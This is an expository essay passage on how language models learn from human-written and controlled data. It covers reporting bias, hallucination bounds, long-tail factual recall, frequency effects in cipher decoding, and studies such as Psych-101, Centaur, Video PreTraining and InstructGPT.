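In the two-box game, the model could avoid the problem by using a tool to look inside a box. Suppose the prize is worth $10 and looking costs $1. Guessing earns $5 on average and looking first earns $9. But the expert never looked, so a perfect model of the records gives looking a probability of zero. It would never look, so training it with rewards couldn't reinforce looking. A developer would first have to train the model on records of people who didn't know where the prize was and looked.

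In retrieval, a program finds relevant documents and adds them to the prompt, which supplies context without a request from the model. *Delusions of Large Language Models* (2025) found retrieval promising against false answers that models give with high confidence, while fine-tuning and asking models to reflect on their answers had limited success. The paper calls these confident false answers delusions, whether or not the model's own earlier words caused them. But context would not prevent every false statement. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) argues that training objectives would produce errors even if the training text contained none.

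Demonstrations can recreate the problem during post-training. If the people who write them know facts that the model hasn't learned, training on their answers may teach it to state facts confidently even when it hasn't learned them. *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2026) cites a 2024 study by Gekhman and colleagues, which found that models learn examples containing new facts more slowly, and that learning them may make the models less accurate about facts they had already learned.

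Training on rewards uses the model's own actions and their consequences. In the gambling game, a model that keeps pulling a bad arm earns less than one that switches, so the training favours switching. Rewards can also teach a model to look things up.

*Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (Penaloza, Vattikonda et al., 2026) tested ways for a model to learn from hints that are available only during training. The tasks included planning trips and serving customers in a simulated shop, where the model could use tools to find a customer's ID from an email address. The hints came from successful attempts by a stronger model, DeepSeek-chat-v3.1. Some listed the tools it had used, with or without the inputs, and others summarized what it had done.

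One network served as both teacher and student, but only the teacher received the hints. In the main method, the student learned from the teacher's attempts, and the teacher lost reward for actions the student was unlikely to take. This discourages the teacher from using a hint to jump to an answer that the student could not have reached. In the other method, the student learned from its own attempts, gaining reward for success and losing it for departing from what the teacher would have done.

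The main method consistently beat the usual approach of training on demonstrations and then on rewards, even when the demonstrations included the stronger model's full reasoning. The other method beat it in some cases. These results show that a model can learn from a better-informed teacher and then act without the teacher's information. The tools probably made this easier, since the student could look up much of the information in the teacher's hints.

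## Rare situations in web-scale text

Hidden context can mislead a model even in situations that people write about every day. Other situations barely appear in text, either because they are rare in life, such as both engines of an airliner failing soon after take-off, or because they are so ordinary that few people describe them. Still others are widely covered, but hardly ever by the people who handled them. Thousands of articles may describe a plane crash, but few texts record what the pilots saw on their instruments and what they tried next.

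### What people write about

How often people write about something is a poor guide to how often it happens. Gordon and Van Durme (2013), in *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, call this mismatch reporting bias. They counted phrases in about a trillion words of web text that Google collected around 2006. "Murdered" appeared 2.8 million times, "breathed" 725,000 times and "hugged" 610,000 times. "Was late" appeared 15 times as often as "was on time".

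Gordon and Van Durme explain the bias partly by the philosopher Paul Grice's principle that people give as much information as the listener needs and no more. People rarely write "the man with two legs", because readers assume it. People also write about what interests them, so dramatic events get coverage far out of proportion to how often they happen. The last column of this table shows Gordon and Van Durme's counts of phrases such as "plane crash" divided by the number of crashes in the United States in 2006.

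| Vehicle | US crashes in 2006 | Mentions in web text | Mentions per crash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Car | 4.3 million | 1.7 million | 0.4 |
| Motorcycle | 101,474 | 269,158 | 2.7 |
| Plane | 83 | 603,933 | 7,300 |

The phrases come from texts about all countries and years, so the last column doesn't show how much coverage a single crash receives. But the differences between the rows are so large that plane crashes must get far more attention than motorcycle crashes.

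A perfect model of this text would reproduce its proportions. These would be correct as predictions of text, but it would be a mistake to read them as facts about the world. Cyc, a hand-built database of general knowledge, once inferred that everyone born before 1900 was famous, because all the people in the database from that time were.

Readers can still infer much of what writers leave unsaid. Gordon and Van Durme point out that "Both my legs hurt" implies that people normally have two legs, and that "I dropped the glass, but it didn't break" implies that dropped glasses often break. Predicting "didn't" in that sentence requires some knowledge of what usually happens to dropped glasses. A language model can therefore learn about many ordinary things that people seldom state. It has much less to learn from when an emergency is rare or the people who handled it never wrote about it.

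### Why a low average loss can hide complete failure

Training lowers the average loss over all the text, so each situation counts in proportion to how often it appears. If situation *s* makes up a share *f*(*s*) of the tokens, and *D*(*s*) is the model's KL divergence per token in that situation, then:

total divergence = Σ *f*(*s*) *D*(*s*)

Suppose one document in ten million describes how to handle a certain emergency, all documents are equally long, and the model's loss on that document is 1 nat per token too high. (A nat is the unit of loss when using natural logarithms, and equals 1.44 bits.) Over 20 tokens, this error makes the model's probability for the human-written text too low by a factor of about 500 million. But it adds only 0.0000001 nats per token to the average loss. Epoch's correction to the estimate of the irreducible loss was 0.13 nats, more than a million times as much,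 so nobody could detect the failure from the average loss.

A dangerous failure can add even less to the overall loss. Suppose the document has 1,000 tokens and states that the left engine has failed, so the pilot must shut down the left one. A person would always write the second "left", but the model gives it a probability of 1% and names the wrong engine 99 times in 100. If the model predicts everything else perfectly, it loses 4.6 nats at that one token, which adds less than 0.0000000005 nats per token to the overall loss.

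The chess model in the earlier example blundered at random about once in 250 moves, so anyone who played it for long would notice. Here, all the mistakes occur in one situation. A test on 1,000 randomly chosen documents has about a 0.01% chance of including that situation, but a pilot facing it gets the wrong advice almost every time.

Training also does little to correct such failures. Improving the model's predictions by 0.001 nats per token across all text lowers the loss as much as eliminating 10,000 failures of 1 nat each. A network with limited capacity can usually lower its loss more by getting slightly better at common text than by fixing rare failures.

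Only a total divergence of exactly zero rules out such failures. Even zero divergence guarantees nothing about situations that have no chance of appearing, which Zhang and colleagues excluded by assumption.

### Estimating how much is missing

One rare situation hardly affects the average, but a million situations that each account for one document in ten million make up a tenth of all text. Many of them may be absent from any particular collection. The Good-Turing estimate, which I. J. Good published in 1953 and which builds on work by Alan Turing, gives the share of future text that will concern things not yet seen:

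chance that the next item is new ≈ *N*₁/*N*

*N* is the number of items in the collection, and *N*₁ is the number that appear exactly once. Suppose a collection of 1,000 statements about birthdays includes 200 about people whom no other statement mentions. If we set aside one statement at random, there is a 20% chance that none of the other 999 mentions the same person. A new statement is in almost the same position, so about 20% of new statements should be about people who aren't in the collection.

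More text lowers this figure only slowly if it keeps bringing in new names. Kalai and Vempala (2023) note in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* that in many kinds of data, the fraction of distinct items that appear only once stays about the same however much data people collect.

### From unseen facts to false statements

Kalai and Vempala use the Good-Turing estimate to show that a good predictor of text will sometimes state falsehoods. They consider arbitrary facts, such as birthdays, which can't be worked out from a rule. They also assume that the model is calibrated, which means roughly that the statements it makes with a given probability have, on average, the same probability in real text. Training on the cross-entropy loss tends to make models calibrated.

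In the birthday example, 20% of real statements are about people who don't appear in the training data, so a calibrated model gives about 20% of its probability to statements about such people. It has no information about their birthdays, and 364 of the 365 possible dates are wrong, so nearly 20% of the birthday statements it generates are false. The people who wrote the real statements knew the dates. Because people rarely write about birthdays they don't know, a model of human text also seldom generates "I don't know."

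*Why Language Models Hallucinate* extends the result to models that answer questions and can say "I don't know". With a probability of at least 99%:

error rate ≥ *N*₁/*N* − 2/*W* − (35 + 6 ln *N*)/√*N* − *δ*

*N* is now the number of training examples, *N*₁ the number of questions answered exactly once in the training data, and *W* the smallest number of wrong answers to any question (364 for birthdays). *δ* measures how far the model is from being calibrated. If the model is calibrated and *N*₁/*N* is 20%, a million examples guarantee an error rate of at least 7.7%. This is well below 20% because the third term is still large. With 100 million examples, the lower bound rises to 18%. The paper also proves that some calibrated model would have an error rate of at most about 20.1% in that case, so the lower bound can't be much higher.

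The model could memorise every birthday in its training data and still satisfy the bound. The bound uses the facts that appear once only to estimate how many are missing from the data.

A perfect model of error-free text would make none of these mistakes, because its probabilities would reflect the right date even for people its training data never mentioned. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* acknowledges this but notes that such a model would need an impractically large amount of training data.

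The theorem makes four simplifying assumptions: all the training statements are true, each fact has only one wording, users ask questions with the same frequencies as in the training data, and every answer to a question is equally likely to be right before any data is seen. The paper argues that relaxing the first three would probably increase the error rate. Relaxing the last may reduce it, because real facts are rarely so arbitrary. A person's name, for example, can hint at their country or decade of birth, which would let a model guess those better than chance.

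*Innovation* (2026) finds that one of Kalai and Vempala's original bounds becomes vacuous once the training data is large enough relative to the number of unseen statements. Removing this limit requires a further assumption about the probabilities of those statements.

A model can also avoid the bound by giving up calibration. A program that answers a fixed list of questions and otherwise says "I don't know" makes no false statements, though it predicts text badly. Post-training could make a language model behave more like this, but *Why Language Models Hallucinate* argues that common tests discourage it by giving no credit for admitting ignorance. On such a test, guessing a stranger's birthday earns 1/365 of a point on average, while "I don't know" earns nothing. If the test deducted a point for each wrong answer, guessing would lose about 0.99 points on average.

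In *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, Miao and Kearns (2025) varied how often facts appeared in the training data and measured how often the models made false statements. They trained very simple models, which predict each item only from the one before it, on 10,000 statements about films. As the share of facts that appeared only once rose from 0 to 100%, the share of the models' statements that were false rose from about 0 to about 50%.

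They also fine-tuned language models on biographies and repeated a small part of the training examples, in some cases only 5%. Because of the repetition, the models were overconfident about those examples and matched the original text less closely, but they made up to 40% fewer false statements without losing accuracy. The reduction was statistically significant in six of the eight configurations they tested.

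Models also make false statements about facts that aren't rare. Most academic papers appear in several reference lists and indexes, so Kalai and Vempala see no statistical reason for models to invent references, yet models have invented them. Kalai and Vempala suggest that a network may lack the capacity to store so many titles along with everything else it has to learn.

### Facts that few documents mention

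In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) measured how a model's accuracy depends on the number of relevant documents in its training data. For example, if the question was where the poet Dante was born, a program counted the documents that mentioned both Dante and Florence. BLOOM, a model with 176 billion parameters, correctly answered 25% of trivia questions that had about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% of those that had about 10,000.

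The counts were rough. The researchers read one supposedly relevant document for each of 300 questions. Only 33% of these documents contained enough information to answer the question, and another 27% contained some useful information.

Rare facts might also be harder to learn for reasons other than their rarity. To check, Kandpal and colleagues trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model on a web collection, then trained another after deleting every document relevant to a sample of questions. The second model did much worse than the first on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It did only slightly worse on questions that originally had few, because the first model rarely answered those correctly anyway. This is good evidence that frequency itself affects accuracy.

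More web text seemed unlikely to help much, because a fact that is rare in one collection is usually rare in others. The researchers ranked the questions by their number of relevant documents in each of five text collections, and the correlations between rankings were 0.87 to 0.97. Larger models did better, but extrapolating the trend suggested that a model would need 10^15 or 10^18 parameters (the paper gives both figures) to do well on questions about rare facts.

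Later models show the same dependence on frequency, though from a much higher level. Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics. The topics ranged from fields with millions of publications to subjects with fewer than 50. The researchers checked the references against databases and scored their accuracy from 0 to 1. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, this formula explained 60% of the variation:

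quality = *σ*(*α* log₁₀ *P* + *β* log₁₀ *S* + *γ*)

*P* is the number of parameters, and *S* is the number of publications on the topic, a proxy for how often the topic appears in the training data. *σ* is an S-shaped curve that rises from 0 to 1, and *α*, *β* and *γ* are constants. In a simpler straight-line fit, ten times as many publications raised the score by about 0.08. Among the Llama models, ten times as many parameters raised it by about 0.22. By these figures, a model ten times larger could score about as well on a topic several hundred times rarer, at least in the middle of the range.

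Smith and colleagues suggest that a network stores more facts than it has independent dimensions, so the facts overlap, and retrieving one brings interference from the others. Frequent facts produce a stronger signal, and larger networks have less interference. They estimate that typical interference falls with the square root of the number of dimensions, so quadrupling the dimensions would halve it. Their results fit this account, but they acknowledge that other explanations could too.

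Some models store rare facts but have trouble retrieving them. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could usually supply it when given the start of the original passage. They counted it as known if the model could usually answer each of four questions about it. Two of these questions reversed the direction of the fact, asking, for example, which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club instead of where Oasis played theirs.

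OpenAI's GPT-5 and Google's Gemini 3 had stored 95 to 98% of the facts, but could not recall 25 to 33% of them without reasoning first. Popular facts were only a few percentage points more likely to be stored than less popular ones, but often more than 25 points more likely to be recalled. Testing on Wikipedia favours the models, because developers are likely to include it in training and may give it extra weight. Facts that exist only on an obscure web page could be much harder to store.

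*Blind Men and the Elephant* (2026) tests newer models on little-known facts and separates partial from complete recall. GPT-5.5 gave at least one verified answer for about 97% of the facts, but recalled only 50% completely. The open model Kimi K3 had the best complete recall, at 52%. Open models with fewer than 10 billion parameters averaged about 5%. The questions differ from those Kandpal and colleagues used, so these results aren't a direct test of their extrapolation. Still, models with far fewer than 10^15 parameters now recall a good deal about obscure subjects.

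### Common and uncommon versions of the same task

Frequency also affects tasks that a simple rule can solve. A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places further along the alphabet. A shift of 13 is common online because people use it to hide spoilers and puzzle solutions. A shift of 12 is just as simple but more than 100 times rarer.

In *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) found that GPT-4 decoded at least half of the shift-cipher messages with shifts of 1, 3 and 13, the three most common shifts, but fewer than 3% with any other shift. With a shift of 13, it decoded 51% of messages that were likely sentences but only 13% of unlikely strings of words.

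McCoy and colleagues explain this with Bayes' rule:

P(message | cipher text) ∝ P(cipher text | message) × P(message)

If the model has learned the cipher perfectly, the first factor is 1 for the right message and 0 for every other, so how likely the message is makes no difference. But suppose the right message contains the word "chanted", and the model gives a first factor of 0.9 to that message and 0.1 to the same sentence with "changed". If the sentence with "changed" is 100 times as likely in ordinary text, it gets 92% of the two sentences' combined probability. GPT-4 made this substitution in one test. When it could barely decode a shift, it sometimes produced a famous quotation instead, such as the opening of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech.

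*Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought* (2024) uses the same ciphers because their difficulty can vary separately from their frequency in web text. A larger shift can take more steps to undo without being rarer. In the study, models that worked through the ciphers step by step showed signs of both memorisation and real reasoning.

*No "Zero-Shot" Without Exponential Data* (2024) counts how often concepts appear in training collections of up to about 400 million image-text pairs, then compares the counts with how well models that link images and text perform on tasks such as classifying pictures. It finds that steady gains in performance require exponentially more examples.

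Training models to reason reduced the effect but did not remove it. *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeated some of the tests on an early version of o1, which OpenAI had trained with rewards to reason before answering. The model decoded 92% of the most likely messages and 47% of the least likely. On most tasks, it did almost equally well on common and rare versions. For example, it formed acronyms from the first letters of words 100% of the time and from the second letters 99.9% of the time.

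A gap reappeared when the tasks became harder. When all the words in a list began with the letter *i*, o1 was much better at sorting them into alphabetical order than into reverse order. It also wrote more reasoning when decoding rarer ciphers. The scores of GPT-4 and o1 don't show how well current models decode ciphers, but the 2026 tests of factual recall show that frequency still matters.

### What can make up for missing examples

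A developer can make a rare task common in training by writing a program that produces any number of messages with a shift of 12, along with the right answers. This also works for arithmetic, chess and other subjects where a program can check the answer. It doesn't work for a stranger's birthday, because a program with no record of the date could only invent one. A flight simulator can generate many engine failures, but the examples are only as accurate as the engineers' understanding of how engines fail. Developers can also pay people to act out or record rare cases.

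Generalising from similar examples helps more in some cases than others. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) tests models on invented verbs. Many models succeeded with at least some verbs when they could easily treat the new verb like a familiar one with a similar meaning. None succeeded in the experiment where this was difficult or impossible. The models included BERT, an early language model, so the result may not hold for the largest current ones.

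A user can describe an unfamiliar situation in the prompt. In *Language Models Struggle to Use Representations Learned In-Context* (2026), models had to work out a structure from sequences in the prompt and then use it for another task. Frontier reasoning models often did much better than open models but did not solve the task completely. Most did reasonably well on a related task when the researchers stated the structure. This suggests that they could use an unfamiliar structure more easily than discover it.

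Retrieval works well for rare facts, but only if someone has written them down. When Kandpal and colleagues gave models a Wikipedia paragraph that contained the answer, accuracy rose dramatically, especially on questions about rare facts. Paragraphs chosen by an ordinary search program also helped, although the program was slightly less likely to find the right one when the fact was rare. A model with such a program doesn't need to memorise a fact that appears only once.

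Reasoning before answering helps a model recall facts it has stored and apply rules it has learned. In Calderon and colleagues' tests, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that models had stored but couldn't recall directly. It also raised GPT-5.6 Sol's complete recall in *Blind Men and the Elephant* by 14 percentage points. But reasoning can't produce an arbitrary fact that the model has neither stored nor looked up.

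Most of this evidence concerns recall. *CoLoTa* (2025) points out that earlier studies of rare knowledge tested how well models memorise facts, and introduces questions that require common-sense reasoning about little-known people, places and things. Recalling obscure facts is weak evidence that a model could handle an unfamiliar emergency.

People also lack examples of most rare situations, but they can look around, ask someone, or try something small and see what happens. Kandpal and colleagues compared models answering from memory with people who could read the relevant text. The people answered questions about rare facts more accurately than questions about common ones, the opposite of the models' pattern. When the models were given the right paragraph, their accuracy followed roughly the same pattern as the people's.

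McCoy and colleagues make a stronger claim for people on tasks with a simple rule. They argue that someone who can decode a shift of 13 probably knows the general method and could decode a shift of 12 equally well. This is plausible for a person working carefully with pen and paper, though many adults have never learned to decode any shift cipher. On obscure facts, the model almost certainly outperforms the median adult, since few people could answer even half of such questions from memory. Puzzles new to both people and models better test how each copes with an unfamiliar situation.

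## Human data collected under controlled conditions

The NLP researcher's imagined experiment, in which people in rooms follow randomly chosen instructions, resembles ordinary laboratory psychology. Psychologists have run small studies of this kind for more than a century, and researchers have recently begun training language models on the results.

### What a designed study fixes

Suppose researchers want to know how well adults can work out the tax on a salary. They choose the salary and the rules, so every record is an attempt at the same task. They draw participants from the whole adult population and note each person's age, education and job. They save the page of rules that participants saw and record whether they opened a calculator, so less of the context is hidden. They keep the wrong answers and the blank ones. They can also give every participant a rare case, such as someone who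 moved abroad halfway through the year.

Such a study also removes the uneven weighting of authors, because everyone answers each question once. Someone who would never write about tax counts as much as an accountant who blogs about it. The covariance in the earlier formula is then zero, and a perfect model's score at temperature 1 is the participants' plain mean.

Some found data comes close to controlled data. The Lichess records include every move by players with known ratings, in games they lost as well as games they won, but they cover only people who chose to play chess.

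### A thousand adults and fifty office tasks

A study could pay 1,000 randomly chosen adults to spend up to half an hour on each of 50 office tasks, such as matching invoices to payments or answering an angry customer. Software would record their screens, keystrokes and finished files. Five of the tasks would contain a rare problem, such as a forged email asking the company to send a supplier's money to a new bank account. The study would produce 50,000 attempts, 5,000 of which would involve situations that web text barely covers.

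Suppose 45% of the participants match the invoices correctly, 35% make a mistake and 20% give up. A perfect model of the recordings, sampled at temperature 1, would produce these outcomes at the same rates and make the same kinds of mistakes along the way. These rates describe a definite population, unlike an average over the people who wrote the text on the web. With 1,000 participants, the 45% would normally be within about 3 percentage points of the true figure for all adults.

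The model's results also depend on how the researchers divide the recordings into training examples. Suppose half of the participants complete about 40 of the 50 tasks and the other half complete about 10. If each training example is a single task, the model imitates a newly chosen participant on each task and completes about 25, a score that hardly any participant got. If each example is a participant's whole session, the model can continue as the same person, and it completes about 40 tasks in half of its sessions and about 10 in the rest.

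A perfect model of these recordings might still fail at a task outside the 50 they cover. The recordings also don't show how people would perform if they had a week to finish, could ask a colleague or risked losing their job. A behavior found in one adult in a thousand has a 37% chance of not appearing in the sample.

Nor would such data hold the model to the participants' average, since a user could still take the most common total from many attempts.

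### Psych-101 and Centaur

No one has published a study like this on such a scale, but Psych-101, a collection of psychology experiments, has some of its features. Binz, Akata and colleagues assembled it from 160 experiments in which 60,092 participants made 10,681,650 choices, and described it in *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (*Nature*, 2025). They picked experiments that had public data on every choice and that they could turn into text without losing much information, then transcribed each one by hand.

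Each transcript covers one person's whole session. In a typical experiment, the participant chooses repeatedly between two slot machines, and the transcript contains the instructions, then each choice and the points won or lost. In other experiments, people remember letters, predict the weather from tarot cards, or pick the odd one out of three objects.

These transcripts largely avoid the problem in the two-box game, because a participant choosing between two slot machines knows only the instructions and the earlier payouts, and the transcript includes both. Their choice is evidence of how they think, but it adds no information about which machine is better.

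Binz and colleagues trained Llama 3.1, a 70-billion-parameter model from Meta, on these transcripts and called the result Centaur. They left Llama's own parameters unchanged and added a small correction to each layer. If a layer multiplies its input *X* by a large matrix *W*, the new output is:

*Y* = *XW* + *αXL*₁*L*₂

*α* sets the size of the correction. *L*₁ reduces the input to eight numbers, and *L*₂ expands these to the size of the output. For a layer with 8,000 inputs and 8,000 outputs, *W* has 64 million values, while *L*₁ and *L*₂ together have 128,000. Across the whole model, the corrections added 0.15% to the number of parameters. The loss counted only predictions of the participants' choices, not of the instructions or the payouts. Training took about five days on one processor.

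The researchers trained Centaur on 90% of the participants in each experiment and tested it on the rest, as well as on experiments that differed from those in the training data. The table gives the loss in nats (lower is better). Losses in different rows aren't comparable, because the tasks offer different choices.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Specialised psychological model |
|---|---|---|---|
| New participants in the same experiments | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
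| A familiar task with a new story | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 |
| Three slot machines instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | none |

A loss of 0.44 means Centaur typically gave the participant's actual choice a probability of about 64%, compared with 56% for Llama. Centaur beat the specialised model in all but one of the experiments that had such a model. In the second test, magic carpets replaced the spaceships in the original story. The specialised model did badly in the third test partly because the researchers had fitted it to the most similar experiment in the training data, which had only two machines.

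Centaur also copies people's failures to some extent. In one experiment, participants predicted the moves of other people or an artificial player in simple economic games. Centaur predicted the human players' moves correctly 64% of the time but the artificial player's only 35% of the time. The original participants showed the same pattern.

### Whether Centaur reads the task

Critics soon questioned whether Centaur used the same information as the participants, starting with Xie and Zhu in *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*. Someone who has pressed the same key five times will often press it again, so a model can predict many choices without understanding the task.

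Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had done best. They removed the instructions in one condition and replaced them in another with an instruction to always answer J. Centaur still predicted participants' choices better than the specialised models on all four tasks, although a system that obeyed the new instruction would have predicted J every time. When Liu and Ding removed everything except the past choices, Centaur still beat the specialised models on two of the four tasks. It always did significantly better with the original text, so it was using some of the information in the text besides the past choices.

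Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, repeated this kind of test on many more experiments. They did not use Centaur, but trained their own models on Psych-101 and measured how much of what eight of them had learned survived when parts of the text were missing:

retention = (ln *k* − loss with parts removed) / (ln *k* − loss with the full text)

*k* is the number of options, so ln *k* is the loss from guessing. With two options, that loss is 0.69. If a model's loss is 0.45 with the full text and 0.49 without the instructions, its retention is 0.84. This was the average retention across 27 experiments when Oh and Gobet removed the instructions. When they also replaced what participants saw and won with vague phrases such as "a shape" and "some points", leaving only a minimal statement of the allowed answers in place of the instructions, retention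 fell to −0.12, which is worse than guessing. With only past choices and that minimal statement, it was −0.26.

These results make it unlikely that such models mostly ignore the task. They may also explain why Liu and Ding found so little effect from removing the instructions, since participants' earlier choices and payouts often reveal what the task is. But the below-chance results need careful interpretation, because a model that merely lacked information could guess and score zero. These models did worse, probably in part because they had never seen text like "a shape" in place of a real shape. A model trained from the start on past choices alone might predict people better than these models did.

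Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials. This hardly changed the models' predictions when the task was to pick the odd one out of three objects, where each trial is independent. It did change their predictions when the task was to choose between money now and money later, where each offer depended on the previous answer. Both results are what we should expect from the design of the tasks.

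### Predicting a choice and playing a whole game

A model can predict people's next choices well without behaving like them. Suppose a participant chooses machine A for 55 trials, notices that machine B now pays more, and chooses B for the other 45. A program that always predicts a repeat of the last choice would be right 98 times out of 99, but it would never switch machines if it made the choices itself.

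Namazova, Brondetta and colleagues (2025), in *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, had Centaur play three such games at temperature 1, adding its own choices to the transcript. In the first, the better of two machines became the worse one halfway through. Centaur switched less clearly than it should have, and in some runs it chose the same machine throughout. The comparison used a simulated learner and no human participants. Unmodified Llama switched more like that learner than Centaur did, even though Centaur was better at predicting the learner's choices.

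The second game, the horizon task, was in Centaur's training data and used human records. People explore more when they have six choices left than when they have one, because they have more time to use what they learn. Centaur did not show this difference. In the third game, a card-sorting test outside its training data, Centaur kept using old rules much longer than people do.

Binz and colleagues had also let Centaur play the horizon task by itself and reported that it earned about as much as people (54.1 points versus 52.8) and explored to a similar degree. The two teams measured different things, so both results may be correct. Two players can earn similar totals while responding differently to the number of choices left.

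Centaur isn't a perfect model, so these failures don't affect the argument about one. Its errors may be small at each choice but compound when it plays by itself.

Other critics pointed to behaviour that no person could produce. Science (2025) reported complaints that Centaur can recall more digits than people can and respond with superhuman reaction times. *Centaur: A model without a theory* describes "wildly implausible behaviour" after simple changes to an experiment or absurd instructions. A perfect model of people would forget digits when they do, but Centaur can read every earlier digit in the transcript, and its architecture doesn't limit its memory to human levels.

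The same critique argues that even a model that behaved like a person would not explain how people think. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) also questions whether predicting behaviour explains it, but praises Psych-101 for bringing many experiments into one format. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) warns that hidden regularities in the dataset may account for some of Centaur's success. The dispute over explanation matters a great deal to psychologists but much less to the question of how well a model would perform, since a model that copied people's behaviour perfectly would get the same results however it worked.

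### A larger dataset and less human-like assistants

Many of the same researchers released a successor to Psych-101, called Psych-201, in 2026. *Post-training makes large language models less human-like* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2026) reports that it contains 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people, which is 2.4 times as many responses and 3.5 times as many participants as Psych-101. It includes more studies of children and of different cultures, and where possible it records each person's age, nationality and questionnaire answers.

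The paper tests Centaur on tasks that were not in its training data, although it is not a reply to Centaur's critics. After training on Psych-101, the model predicted people better by an average of 0.28 standard deviations (Cohen's *d*, where 0.2 is usually called small). This supports the claim that Centaur learned something general, but it does not address how Centaur behaves when it plays by itself.

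The main finding is that ordinary language models from three families predicted participants' responses slightly worse after post-training than before it. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for training to follow instructions and 0.14 for training to reason. In the Qwen family, the gap from instruction training grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models kept getting better at predicting people.

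Greater certainty does not fully explain why post-trained models match people less well. Binz and colleagues found that these models' most probable answers also matched people's less often, and making a model more certain by lowering the temperature would not change its most probable answer. The effect of post-training was largest in tasks about language and reasoning. For reasoning, they suggest that base models capture people's mental shortcuts and biases, which training for correct answers then overwrites. A post-trained model is therefore a poorer guide to how people behave than its base model, sometimes because it answers correctly where people make mistakes.

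The researchers also gave the models details about the participant, such as age, education and nationality, in a short interview. This made almost no difference to how well the models predicted that person's choices, with effects between −0.02 and 0.02. Prompting a model to answer as a certain type of person may change the style of the answer without making it more like what a particular person of that type would do.

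### Using a few recordings to label many videos

Controlled data can also make found data more useful. Millions of people have posted videos of themselves playing Minecraft, a game about gathering materials and building things. The videos show what happened on screen but not which keys the player pressed, so a program can't learn to play by copying the keystrokes.

Baker, Akkaya and colleagues at OpenAI solved this problem in two steps in *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (2022). They paid contractors to play while software recorded the screen and every key press and mouse movement. They used about 2,000 hours of these recordings to train a network to infer the player's action at any moment from the video before and after it. This is much easier than predicting what a player will do next. For example, if the inventory opens in the next frame, the player has just pressed the key that opens it.

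The network then labelled the actions in about 70,000 hours of online video, 35 times as much as the contractors had recorded. At 20 actions a second, that came to around 5 billion actions. The researchers trained a second network to predict each action from the earlier video alone, so it could play the game. Without further training, it could chop down trees and turn the wood into a crafting table. After training with rewards, it made a diamond pickaxe, which can take skilled players 20 minutes or more, in about 2.5% of its ten-minute games. Programs that learned from rewards alone could not learn such tasks.

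The contractors supplied only the link between actions and what appears on the screen, and the online players supplied most of the skill. This worked because the screen shows nearly everything a Minecraft player knows, apart from memories and plans. Written proofs leave out the working process, and the same method could help recover it. Recordings of people thinking aloud while they write could replace the invented thoughts that Ruan and colleagues used, and could train a model to infer such thoughts from finished text. But finished text contains much less evidence of the writer's thoughts than the screen does of a player's key presses.

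### Paid demonstrations and records of work

OpenAI used controlled human data to train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes how the company selected about 40 contractors with a screening test and had them write good answers to roughly 13,000 prompts. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on these answers, then on the contractors' rankings of the model's own answers. People preferred the answers of the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger.

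Like the Minecraft recordings, the demonstrations were a small amount of paid work that made a large amount of found data more useful. But they were less controlled than a psychology experiment. The contractors were trying to write good answers, and the training text contained their finished answers but not their failed attempts or the pages they had consulted. A perfect model of these demonstrations would match 40 selected people doing their best, so we could learn little from it about the average adult.

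Developers have since paid for work that is closer to people's jobs. Bloomberg reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had more than 100 former investment bankers building financial models at $150 an hour to help train its systems. In January 2026, Wired reported that the company was asking contractors to upload real files from their past jobs for use in evaluating its models. OpenCUA, a 2025 project led by researchers at the University of Hong Kong, recorded people's screens and actions as they used more than 200 applications and websites, then had a language model write the reasoning behind each action.

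These collections are controlled to different degrees. A file from a past job is close to found text, because the contractor chose which work to send and the file doesn't show how they made it. The OpenCUA recordings keep each step but lack the person's thoughts. In each case the buyer wants good work and has little reason to keep bad attempts or recruit people who are bad at the task. The data can therefore produce a more capable model while showing less about the average human than a psychology experiment would.

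### Limits of size, motivation and variety

Controlled datasets are tiny compared with the data used to train language models. Psych-101 has about 254 million tokens, and Olmo 3's main training stage used about 23,000 times as many. If each attempt in the imaginary office study produced 5,000 tokens, the study would be about the size of Psych-101. At half an hour per attempt, it would take 25,000 hours of work and cost $500,000 at $20 an hour. Collecting as many tokens as Olmo 3 used would take nearly 600 million hours, or about 300,000 people working full time for a year, and cost about $12 billion. Hiring bankers at $150 an hour would raise the cost to about $89 billion.

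Data from more people doing the same tasks would also add little. Oh and Gobet trained models on a sixteenth of the participants in each experiment, then doubled the number four times. For their largest model, the doublings lowered the loss by 0.016, 0.013, 0.009 and 0.008 nats. Every training set included all 160 experiments, so the study did not measure the effect of adding new kinds of task, which Oh and Gobet expect to be more useful.

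Another limitation, which Binz and colleagues acknowledge, is that Psych-101 is strongly biased towards people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic countries. It also leaves out experiments that researchers can't express in words, so it contains little data on how people see or move. Because the same people did not take part across experiments in either Psych-101 or Psych-201, neither dataset can show whether someone who is good at one task is good at another. A model of either dataset therefore can't reproduce the spread of total scores in the office study, where half of the participants completed 40 tasks and half completed 10.

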